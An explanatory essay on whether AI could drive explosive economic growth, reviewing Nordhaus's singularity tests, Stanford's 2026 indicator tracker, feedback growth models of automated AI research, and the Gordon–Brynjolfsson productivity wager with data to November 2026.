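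As machines take over production, capital's share of income should rise towards 100%. Nordhaus measured this share as all income other than employees' pay, from 1948 to 2015, for the whole economy and for businesses outside farming. Both shares had risen, by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000. This test was positive, but at the faster rate the share would not reach 80% until 2100, give or take 20 years. At 0.2 points a year, it would take about two centuries. Nordhaus warned that part of the rise might come from housing or measurement errors.

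Nordhaus reasoned that a singularity would make the ratio of capital to output rise at an accelerating rate, as improving information capital accumulated. He compared quality-adjusted private capital with business output since 1960 and counted the test as negative, because the ratio had fallen slowly and then stayed nearly constant. Information capital had grown only modestly faster than output, and there was too little of it to raise the overall ratio.

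Information capital should also become a larger part of all capital, and eventually nearly all of it. Its share of the value of private assets rose between 1960 and 2012, mostly because of intellectual property such as software, although the share of computers and similar equipment fell in the latest years. Nordhaus counted the test as positive, but at that rate information capital would not reach the 80% mark within a century.

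The last test was for productivity growth missing from official figures. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that Silicon Valley was seeing an explosion of productivity that nobody could measure well. Nordhaus reasoned that if computers and software were improving much faster than the statistics recorded, the industries using them would seem to get more and more output from the same inputs, and TFP growth would speed up outside the technology industries. He found no broad acceleration up to 2014, so this test was negative too, although he accepted that statistics understate progress in some products, such as mobile phones.

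Besides these six tests, Nordhaus checked whether people were spending a growing share of their money on goods whose production was improving quickly, which would raise overall growth. He compared prices and spending for 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. Where prices fell fastest, the share of spending tended to fall slightly, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. However, six information-technology categories, including internet services and telephones, gained a larger share. In his model, even a strong shift in spending can raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving industry, so it can't cause a singularity.

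Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near", contradicting the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book. In the published introduction, he called this conclusion tentative and said the tests could give early warning of a singularity. The first version of the paper had seven tests, including one of whether the price of capital goods was falling ever faster, as it should when a singularity approaches. Futurism reported that the economy met two of the seven. The list of tests later changed, but this did not affect his conclusion.

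### What the tests could miss

Nordhaus's crossing dates assume that present trends continue at the same pace, but in a singularity they would accelerate. In his own simulation, growth looks ordinary for most of the time and then rises sharply. If capital's share of income starts at 40% and rises by a constant 0.47 points a year, it takes 85 years to reach 80%. If the yearly rise doubles every ten years, it takes about 32 years. The crossing dates of a century or more show how slowly the trends were moving, but they don't predict when a singularity would come if one had started.

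The data also predate modern AI, since the spreadsheets in Nordhaus's published data and code (2021) date from 2014 to 2019. This matters most for the elasticity, because past estimates reflect how well past machines could replace people. A spreadsheet program can replace a clerk at adding figures, but not at answering a customer's letter. If AI can do both, the elasticity may rise, and Nordhaus saw no reason why it should stay constant.

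The model also leaves out the process Good described, in which better machines speed up further improvement. In Nordhaus's simulation, computers improve by 10% a year however intelligent they become, and growth accelerates only because people keep investing in more of them. Nordhaus mentions growth models in which knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, but sets them aside, partly because productivity had not accelerated and partly because they omit diminishing returns to research. He does accept, more informally, that superintelligent machines might automate existing tasks faster than people invent new ones.

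An intelligence explosion would probably begin inside a few AI companies, but the tests measure the whole economy. If those companies produced 1% of national output and doubled it in a year, national growth would rise by only about one percentage point. Better research methods at those companies might not show up in the tests until other firms bought the resulting products and learned to use them.

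In Yudkowsky's schedule, an extreme example of the problem, computer speed doubles infinitely many times in four years, and all but the first three doublings take place in the last six months. The process would end before economists had that year's productivity figures. Nordhaus expected the displacement of workers to give people plenty of warning, which is reasonable for a process that takes 70 years, as in his simulation, but not for one that takes four.

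In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter accepted weak productivity growth and slow trends in capital as evidence against a singularity soon. Based only on economic arguments of this kind, they would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but would still give some weight to an early one. They also thought Nordhaus's paper relied on rather little data from a short period, and on strong assumptions about what technical change would look like.

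The tests are therefore evidence that no economic singularity was under way by about 2015. They are much weaker evidence about whether one will begin later, and they do not test whether people could prevent it.

### Stanford's indicators in 2026

In June 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* introduced an updated set of tests, a tracker of twelve American data series that should rise if AI is causing explosive growth. As of May, the lab found no evidence of this in seven series, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two, with no decisive evidence overall. The lab later renamed the tracker from the Takeoff Tracker to the Transformation Tracker.

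The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) gives the readings for 1 July. One series, real interest rates, had moved from no evidence to mild evidence, which brought the count to six, four and two.

| Series | Evidence on 1 July 2026 | What the lab observed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | None | Near its historical average |
| Growth of TFP | None | No break from recent levels |
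| Growth of labour productivity | None | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of electronics spending, through the supply chain | None | Flat or slightly falling |
| The same share in the industry where it is highest | None | Flat, and below its earlier peak |
| Growth of energy consumption | None | Near its historical average |
| Real interest rates | Mild | High, but not decisively outside the usual range |
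| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |

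The supply-chain series come closest to Good's idea of machines that build machines. When someone buys a computer for $1,000, part of the money pays the maker's workers, part goes to the owners of its factory, and the rest buys components, whose makers divide it up in the same way. The lab traces the money back through every supplier and adds up the share that goes to capital. A share of 100% would mean that nobody had to work at any stage, so machines could reproduce themselves without human labour. There is no sign that the share is moving towards 100%.

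To rate a series, the lab usually estimates the trend and the normal fluctuations around it from 1997 to 2019 data. It then simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010 and only the fluctuations had continued. If the latest one-year average is higher than 80% of the simulations, the lab calls it mild evidence for explosive growth, and if it is higher than 95%, strong evidence. A result in the lowest 20% counts as evidence against explosive growth.

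This method gives a high rating to any series that has risen steadily since 2010, even if it hasn't sped up. The lab chose this rule because it treats a lasting trend as evidence. But both series with strong evidence have risen without speeding up, and they closely match the two tests that Nordhaus counted as positive. He found the same upward trends before modern AI existed and thought they pointed to a singularity a century away, so the strong ratings mostly confirm that old trends have continued.

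Some high ratings would also occur by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the series were independent, about 20% of them, or two or three out of twelve, would show at least mild evidence of explosive growth. In July six did, and none counted against it. This is more than chance would usually produce, but the series overlap, since software enters two of them, and long-running trends push several of them up anyway.

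Real interest rates are the most useful series for early warning. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. Rates could therefore rise before growth does, if enough people saw an explosion coming. The lab uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds. But government borrowing can also push these yields up, so the move to mild evidence doesn't show that investors expect explosive growth.

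The lab left out three of Nordhaus's tests. Good estimates of the elasticity are hard to keep up to date, and the official accounts can't be used to measure the productivity growth they miss. The lab hopes to add a measure of that growth later.

It dropped the ratio of capital to output for a different reason, which is that an explosion might make the ratio fall. Nordhaus's own equations support this, because in the limiting case each unit of capital produces more and more output. He expected the ratio to rise because statisticians who adjust for quality count a better computer as more capital. Even if it does rise, the rise need not keep accelerating. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, information per unit of output climbs from 1 to about 7 as information grows a hundredfold, and eventually levels off at about 11.

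The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes some evidence on whether AI replaces workers, though it doesn't track the elasticity. It uses payroll records from 25,000 firms to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Young workers did worse in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, but the lab found no such pattern where people use AI as a collaborator.

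These figures suggest that AI can already replace some junior workers, but they are far from showing that it can replace labour in general. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample in November 2022. Among workers of all ages, employment grew 1.1% a year even in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed. The cause is also in dispute. One study that the lab cites attributes a similar fall in junior hiring to remote work, and several others find no link between such exposure and total employment.

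Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported in February that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thought productivity growth had doubled in 2025. In July, the lab he directs still found no break, possibly because its comparison period includes the computer revival, so one good year doesn't stand out. The Federal Reserve (2026) also saw limited signs of a broad transformation in output and employment in July, although financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI.

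Brynjolfsson is still concerned despite these readings. In July he helped organise a statement, joined by sixteen Nobel laureates and described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The statement doesn't conflict with the tracker, because it is about what AI may do, while the tracker measures what has already reached the national accounts.

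The tracker may not show soon whether an explosion is coming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ended in February 2026, economists expected AI to be far more capable by 2030 but expected output and TFP to stay close to their historical trends. If they are right, the main growth series will look normal in 2030, whether or not an explosion follows.

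## Why slow growth may not rule out an explosion

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth looked ordinary for decades before it exploded. The same can happen if better technology speeds up the search for still better technology, the process Good described and Nordhaus left out. Slow growth so far is therefore weaker evidence against an explosion than it first appears, though it rules out some versions of the idea.

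### The feedback equation

The simplest model has one quantity, A, the level of technology:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+b)

The left side is the speed at which technology improves, and c is a constant. If b is zero, technology grows by the same percentage every year. If b is above zero, the growth rate is c × A^b, which rises as technology improves. Solving the equation gives the growth rate t years after it stood at g₀:

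growth rate = g₀ / (1 − b × g₀ × t)

If growth starts at 2% a year and b is 0.5, then b × g₀ is 0.01, and the formula becomes 2% / (1 − 0.01t).

| Year | Growth rate (% a year) | Level of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 4 | 4 |
| 75 | 8 | 16 |
| 90 | 20 | 100 |
| 99 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 100 | Infinite | Infinite |

An economist in year 10 couldn't tell this from steady growth, because ordinary fluctuations are larger than the 0.2-point difference. Even after 50 years, growth is only 4%. But each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before. When growth passes 20%, Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity, only ten years are left.

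Some models of an intelligence explosion predict that technology will become infinite in a finite time, which nobody expects to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) traces this prediction to the assumption that improvement is continuous. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity only if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If every round takes at least a day, technology stays finite forever.

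Technology can still advance very fast. If each round takes a year and adds the square of the current level, technology starting at 1 reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million in the fifth year. Ord thinks growth of this kind, faster than exponential but never infinite, is much easier to reach than a true singularity. If a growth formula does diverge in a particular year, that year is best read as a date by which something the model leaves out must have begun to limit growth.

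The formula allows for a long period of slow growth but not for a decline in the growth rate, which always rises when b is above zero. Gordon found that growth in American output per hour slowed after 1970. If growth had been at its earlier average of 2.82% in 1970, it would have reached 7.4% by 2014 with b at 0.5, or 3.2% with b at 0.1. Bad luck could hide a slight acceleration for ten or twenty years, but probably not for 44. The slowdown therefore counts against a smooth explosion, at least in the United States.

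### World output since 10,000 BCE

A defender of the smooth version can reply that one country over one century is too small a sample. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted the feedback equation, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. His best estimate of b was 0.55, close to the value in the example. In the fitted model, the median year of explosion is 2047, and the chance that output never explodes is negligible.

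Roodman, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doesn't take the infinity literally either. He uses the result to challenge the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of a new acceleration, but he allows for collapse. In one of his simulations, growth towards the explosion uses up natural resources and output falls to zero.

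The model fits recent decades badly. Since 1960, world output has come in lower and lower within the model's predicted range. Roodman's median date for the explosion was 2031 when he used data up to 2000, but 2047 when he used data up to 2019. The equation also fails when he applies it to income per person, where the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE.

An older forecast from the same equation has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 2,000 years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion and growing by less than 1% a year. The growth rate peaked within about ten years of the forecast. The curve described population well until growth stopped bringing more growth.

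### Growth that changes regime

Why growth stopped accelerating matters for AI. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, tries to explain why world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about the last 150. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people and the feedback loop ended.

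In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that the most plausible growth models assume diminishing returns to research. In those models, the population has to grow exponentially just to keep technology growing at a constant rate, so it is not surprising that growth hasn't accelerated since 1880. But the same models allow explosive growth whenever more output leads to more researchers.

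Machines that could do researchers' work would restore the feedback loop. A company can't use its profits to double the world's supply of scientists within a year, but it can buy more chips and run more copies of a program. On this view, until machines replace researchers, the number of human researchers sets the pace of growth and the feedback is too weak to cause an explosion. Afterwards b may be above zero. Gordon and Nordhaus measured growth only before this change, so their figures can't be used to estimate how strong the feedback would be after it.

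Economic growth seems to have jumped to a faster rate before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) found that three modes of growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry, describe two million years of world output well. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred during each mode, and each new mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson says this "weakly suggests" that a new mode could appear within a century, with output doubling in days. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so a mode a hundred times faster would double it in about ten weeks.

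Three growth modes provide only two examples of a transition, which is very little evidence for whether there will be another or how large it would be. But Hanson's account avoids the main problem with Roodman's. Growth is steady within each mode, so a few slow decades at the end of the industrial mode don't contradict Hanson's account.

Recent work on productivity also favours sudden changes over a smooth curve. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that in most countries and periods total factor productivity rises by about the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, growth is 2% at first but only 1% once productivity reaches 200. Higher productivity doesn't bring larger gains, so there is no sign of explosive feedback. But looking further back, in *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that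 the yearly gain rose abruptly around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

The slowdown since 1970 doesn't refute the regime-change theory, because the theory predicts nothing unusual before the change. For the same reason, the theory is hard to test, and a good decade for productivity wouldn't support it either. Long-run economic history shows that a loop between output and ideas can accelerate growth, but it doesn't show that machines will be able to complete that loop.

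### Ideas that get harder to find

A feedback loop can also be complete but too weak to cause an explosion. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which compared the growth of several technologies with the research that went into them. The number of transistors on a chip still doubled about every two years, but this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. To keep the economy growing at a constant rate, the country had to double its research effort every 13 years.

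The economist Charles Jones had built this difficulty into a growth model in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises, so there can be no explosion.

Suppose AI systems do all the research. If A measures how efficiently they use computing power, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Ord shows that the exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − β. This gives the feedback equation again, with b = λ − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, b is 0.3 and growth accelerates. If β is instead 1.2, b is −0.4 and growth slows.

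So ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself prevent an explosion. The outcome depends on whether β is larger than λ, which economists can estimate by counting how many times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. If it doubles more than once, the extra AI researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

In Bloom's figures, the return on research effort varies widely by technology. From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which is roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. For the whole economy, productivity growing 1.5% a year takes 46 years to double, and research effort has to double about three and a half times in that period, so each doubling of effort yields about 0.3 doublings of productivity. Automating AI research could set off an explosion if that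 research resembles chip-making, but won't if it resembles the economy in general.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects estimates of this ratio for software, including 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. Most of the margins of error include one, so these estimates don't settle whether the ratio for AI research is above or below one.

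Roodman answers Bloom differently. Output pays for capital and people as well as research, and these also help produce more output. In his model, growth can therefore accelerate even while the returns to research fall. This helps explain growth in the distant past, when population responded to output. It is less useful for explaining a software explosion, which is supposed to happen too quickly for the rest of the economy to respond.

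### The tasks that machines can't do

The calculation so far assumes that machines do all the research. In "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017), which much of the later work builds on, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens when machines do only part of it. They treat production and research as collections of tasks that machines take over one by one. If machines take over all of them, growth can become explosive. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit growth, as labour does in Nordhaus's model when the elasticity of substitution is low. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

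However, this ceiling keeps rising as long as the human share of the work keeps shrinking. If AI does 90 days of a 100-day research project instantly, the project still takes ten days. If AI then learns to do half of what remains, the project takes five days, and another such step cuts it to two and a half.

Tadepalli uses this point to soften the requirement. In his model, an explosion can occur even though AI never automates research completely, if the human share shrinks fast enough. The systems must also become more efficient at the tasks they already do, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks with less computing power for each. Fast progress on one condition can't make up for slow progress on the other.

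Benjamin Jones (2025), who also worked on the earlier paper, extends this reasoning to other kinds of research, from software to cancer treatment. He finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. An AI system could therefore greatly speed up software research and still do little for a field that has to wait for clinical trials.

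### Experiments and computing power

Even a perfect automated researcher would have to test its ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments could slow the feedback loop.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 already went into experiments and only about 10% into final training runs. If a company had ten times as many automated researchers and the same chips for experiments, each researcher could run only a tenth as many experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and need fewer. Two of the nine co-authors had tried to measure how far labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

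Some software improvements may also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency in the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best ideas work only when companies build bigger models, progress in software will stall soon after computing power stops growing. But companies may have found ideas suited to large models because they were building large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for and find different ideas.

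AI could help to produce more chips, too. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50%. It gives 65% for AI that also designs better chips and 80% for AI that expands chip production, taking each feedback loop by itself. These figures are subjective estimates. The loops with better odds also take longer, because they require new factories and power stations.

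*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model, in which higher output also funds more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation advances fast enough. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the wider literature, find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, but that automating research alone might not be enough.

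People have more opportunities to intervene in feedback loops that depend on chips and buildings. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Measuring the feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to find out whether the loop is already strong enough. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", which is a weaker condition than growth towards infinity. It requires the product of three numbers to be greater than one:

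return to research × research gained per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. The economists set it at 1, using estimates that both roughly triple every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. A model gains about 6.5 points when effective computing power rises 2.7-fold, whether from more chips or from better algorithms. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point makes research more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

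Nobody has measured that gain properly, so the economists make a rough estimate. Anthropic's best public model had risen 16 points since February 2025, when the evidence that AI sped up engineers at all was weak. In a later survey, the company's technical staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. The economists think the staff probably exaggerated, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. They conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

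The result depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The paper cites one estimate of tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may have grown much faster than threefold since companies began using AI agents heavily, which would raise the threshold. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the latest models may add more. In a note for METR (2026) on an earlier version, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

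Tadepalli reached an equally uncertain result in October using a different method. He estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of research staff grows about 2.4-fold. Efficiency thus doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of staff, barely above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. If research inputs tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume after including computing power, that figure would be only 0.84.

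His other condition, that the human share of research shrinks fast enough, looks easier to meet. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But he takes his distribution of task lengths from 96 test tasks, and he assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Deciding which line of research to pursue, for example, may be hard for AI for reasons other than the time it takes.

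When Tadepalli varied all his estimates within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it partly reflects the ranges he chose. His model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which would make an explosion harder. In his model, the uncertainty that matters most is the speed of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

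### Signs to look for before the change

National growth figures can't distinguish the two theories in advance, so the evidence has to come from AI research itself, mostly from data that companies don't publish.

If growth is about to speed up, each new model should add more to research productivity than the last, with the gain per point of capability rising from around 9% towards 15% and beyond. If slow growth continues, the gain should level off or fall as AI finishes the tasks that suit it best. Companies could measure this by giving some teams a new model a few weeks before others and comparing their results. This would be far more reliable than asking staff how productive they feel.

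The share of research that only people can do should also keep shrinking in the first case and level off at some minimum in the second. Lines of code are a poor guide to this share, and it would be better to track how often people still have to choose the experiments, notice that a result is wrong or abandon a line of work.

Observers could easily mistake fast progress in one part of AI research for an approaching explosion. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%, but making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total by only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect them where results are easy to check. An approaching explosion should also bring gains in the slow parts of research,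 including the design of new kinds of model.

The clearest evidence would come from a company that stopped adding people and chips. Staff and computing power have both been growing two- or threefold a year, so nobody knows how much of the progress would continue without that growth. A company could test this on a small scale by fixing one research group's staff and computing budget for a year and upgrading only its AI systems. If the group's algorithms improved by a larger percentage each quarter, the better AI would be more than making up for the growing difficulty of the work. If the percentage shrank each quarter, the difficulty would be growing faster than the AI's ability to handle it.

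## The wager between Gordon and Brynjolfsson, and productivity since 2020

Gordon has bet Erik Brynjolfsson that American productivity growth will stay slow in the 2020s. Brynjolfsson's Stanford lab runs the tracker of possible signs of explosive growth. The two men registered the wager on Long Bets, a website for long-range predictions, with a stake of $400. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that it is "more of a reputational bet".

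Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private nonfarm business grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Both *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post by one of his business partners, and The National Interest's *Can America Bounce Back From the Pandemic With a New Roaring Twenties?* quote these terms. Gordon had pointed out that productivity grew only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so Brynjolfsson needed the rate to rise by more than 60%. The Congressional Budget Office also forecast growth below 1.8%, at 1.5% a year for 2021–25 and 1.4% for 2026–31, according to The National Interest.

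The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes nonfarm business productivity every quarter. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) explains that the figures cover the hours of everyone working in the sector, including the self-employed and unpaid family members. The sector excludes farms, general government, non-profit organisations and households, and accounts for about 76% of GDP. Productivity usually grows faster there than in the whole economy, so the 1.8% threshold isn't directly comparable with the 1.2% a year that Gordon forecast in 2016.

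### Why gains might come late

Brynjolfsson's case relies on the history of earlier technologies. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their factory floors around electric power (Mint, 2026). Computers also disappointed at first, and the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But productivity grew more than 2.8% a year in the decade to 2005, according to Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020). Much of that revival came from retailers, which used computers to reorganise their deliveries and stock.

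Brynjolfsson and his colleagues Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson expect measured productivity to dip before it rises, a pattern they call a J-curve. Suppose an office of 100 people handles 10,000 insurance claims a week. For a year, ten of them stop handling claims and redesign the work around AI, while the other 90 handle 9,000 a week. Measured output per hour falls 10%. The new method is an investment, like a new machine, but statisticians don't count it as output because nobody sells it. When the ten return, the office handles 12,000 claims a week. Measured productivity has risen by a third in a year, but it is only 20% higher than before the redesign.

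The Silicon Valley law firm Wilson Sonsini seems to be near the bottom of such a curve. It built an AI tool to review cloud service agreements, but its lawyers still have to supervise the tool as they would a new employee. The firm's chief innovation officer told Marketplace that this would theoretically slow them down at first.

The J-curve can explain slow growth as well as fast growth, which makes it hard to refute. If productivity stagnates, firms may be investing in reorganisation, or AI may not be very useful to them. The wager helps by setting a demanding deadline. Brynjolfsson says electricity took about 30 years to produce its full benefits, three times the length of the bet. He expects AI to be much faster because people can use it without specialised equipment or skills.

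Gordon doubts that AI can automate enough work to matter much, and the slowness of past technologies to raise productivity also improves his chances somewhat. ChatGPT appeared almost three years into the decade, so even a delay half as long as electricity's would put most of the gains after the wager's deadline. Gordon can therefore win even if AI eventually raises productivity a lot.

Brynjolfsson thinks the wait for productivity gains is already ending. In February 2026 he wrote in the *Financial Times* that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". According to Fortune (2026), his evidence was that BLS had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output in the fourth quarter appeared to be growing 3.7% a year. Employers seemed to be producing much more with very few extra workers. But the first official estimate of that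 quarter's growth, published days later, was only 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. The economist Torsten Slok, who was less convinced from the start, saw no sign of AI in the profit margins of most large companies and wrote that AI might or might not follow a J-curve.

### The figures from 2020 to November 2026

BLS reports each quarter's productivity growth as an annual rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. This makes short disturbances look larger. In the second quarter of 2020, during the first lockdowns, productivity grew at an annual rate of 10.6%, which means it rose about 2.6% in three months. AP's *US productivity increases 4.9% in third quarter* (2020) reports the next quarter's annual rate as 4.9%.

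Most of these gains came from changes in who was working, not from anyone working better. investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020) points out that low-wage workers left during the lockdowns and then returned, which made it impossible to tell real productivity changes from statistical noise. Suppose 100 waiters each produce $20 of output an hour and 100 lawyers each produce $80, for an average of $50. If half the waiters lose their jobs, the average rises to $60 even though nobody produces more.

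The surge still raised hopes of a new boom. AEI, an American think tank, cites a paper in which Gordon and Hassan Sayed noted that some people attributed the surge partly to automation and artificial intelligence. In the third quarter of 2021, productivity fell at a rate of 5.2%, according to Forexlive's *US nonfarm productivity (revised) -5.2% versus -4.9% expected* (2021).

Productivity growth since then has been stronger and more durable. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* puts it at 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* ("Wage-related inflation pressure eases in the US"), a 2026 article in the Polish newspaper Parkiet, gives BLS's revised annual figures as 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. BLS published its latest release on 5 November 2026.

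| Quarter | Earlier estimate (annual rate, %) | Later estimate (annual rate, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6 | None yet |

Productivity growth rose from 0.8% to 2.1% to 3.6% over the first three quarters of 2026. This may not be a lasting acceleration, because the rate was also above 4% in the middle of 2025 and fell below 1% within three quarters. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew 2.1%, slightly less than in 2025 and well below the 3.2% of 2024. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output grew 3.7% in the third quarter while hours worked grew only 0.1%.

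In March, BLS (2026) reduced its estimates of hours worked in six quarters of 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged. This raised its estimate of average productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The estimate fell to 2.1% in August and returned to 2.2% in November.

That average is well above the 1.5% a year of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. If growth had stayed at 1.5%, Americans would now produce about 5% less per hour than they do. But 2.2% is very close to the BLS average of 2.1% since 1947, so productivity growth has so far only returned to its long-run rate after an unusually slow period.

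### What each side needs

Brynjolfsson is ahead. Counting from the last quarter of 2019, as BLS does, 27 of the wager's 40 quarters have passed. Productivity has grown 2.2% a year in that time, or about 15.8% in total. To win, he needs average growth of 1.8% a year over the decade, or 19.5% in total. Productivity therefore has to grow only about 3.2% more in the remaining three and a quarter years, which is just under 1.0% a year.

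| Average growth for the rest of the decade (% a year) | Average for the whole decade (% a year) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.64 | Gordon |
| 1.1, as in the 2010s | 1.84 | Brynjolfsson |
| 1.5, as in 2007–19 | 1.97 | Brynjolfsson |
| 2.2, as since late 2019 | 2.20 | Brynjolfsson |
| 4.1 | 2.81 | Brynjolfsson |

Brynjolfsson would probably still win, though narrowly, if productivity growth returned to the slow pace of the 2010s. But if BLS later revised average growth to date from 2.2% down to 2.0%, he would need about 1.4% a year for the rest of the decade, so he would lose if growth only matched the 2010s pace.

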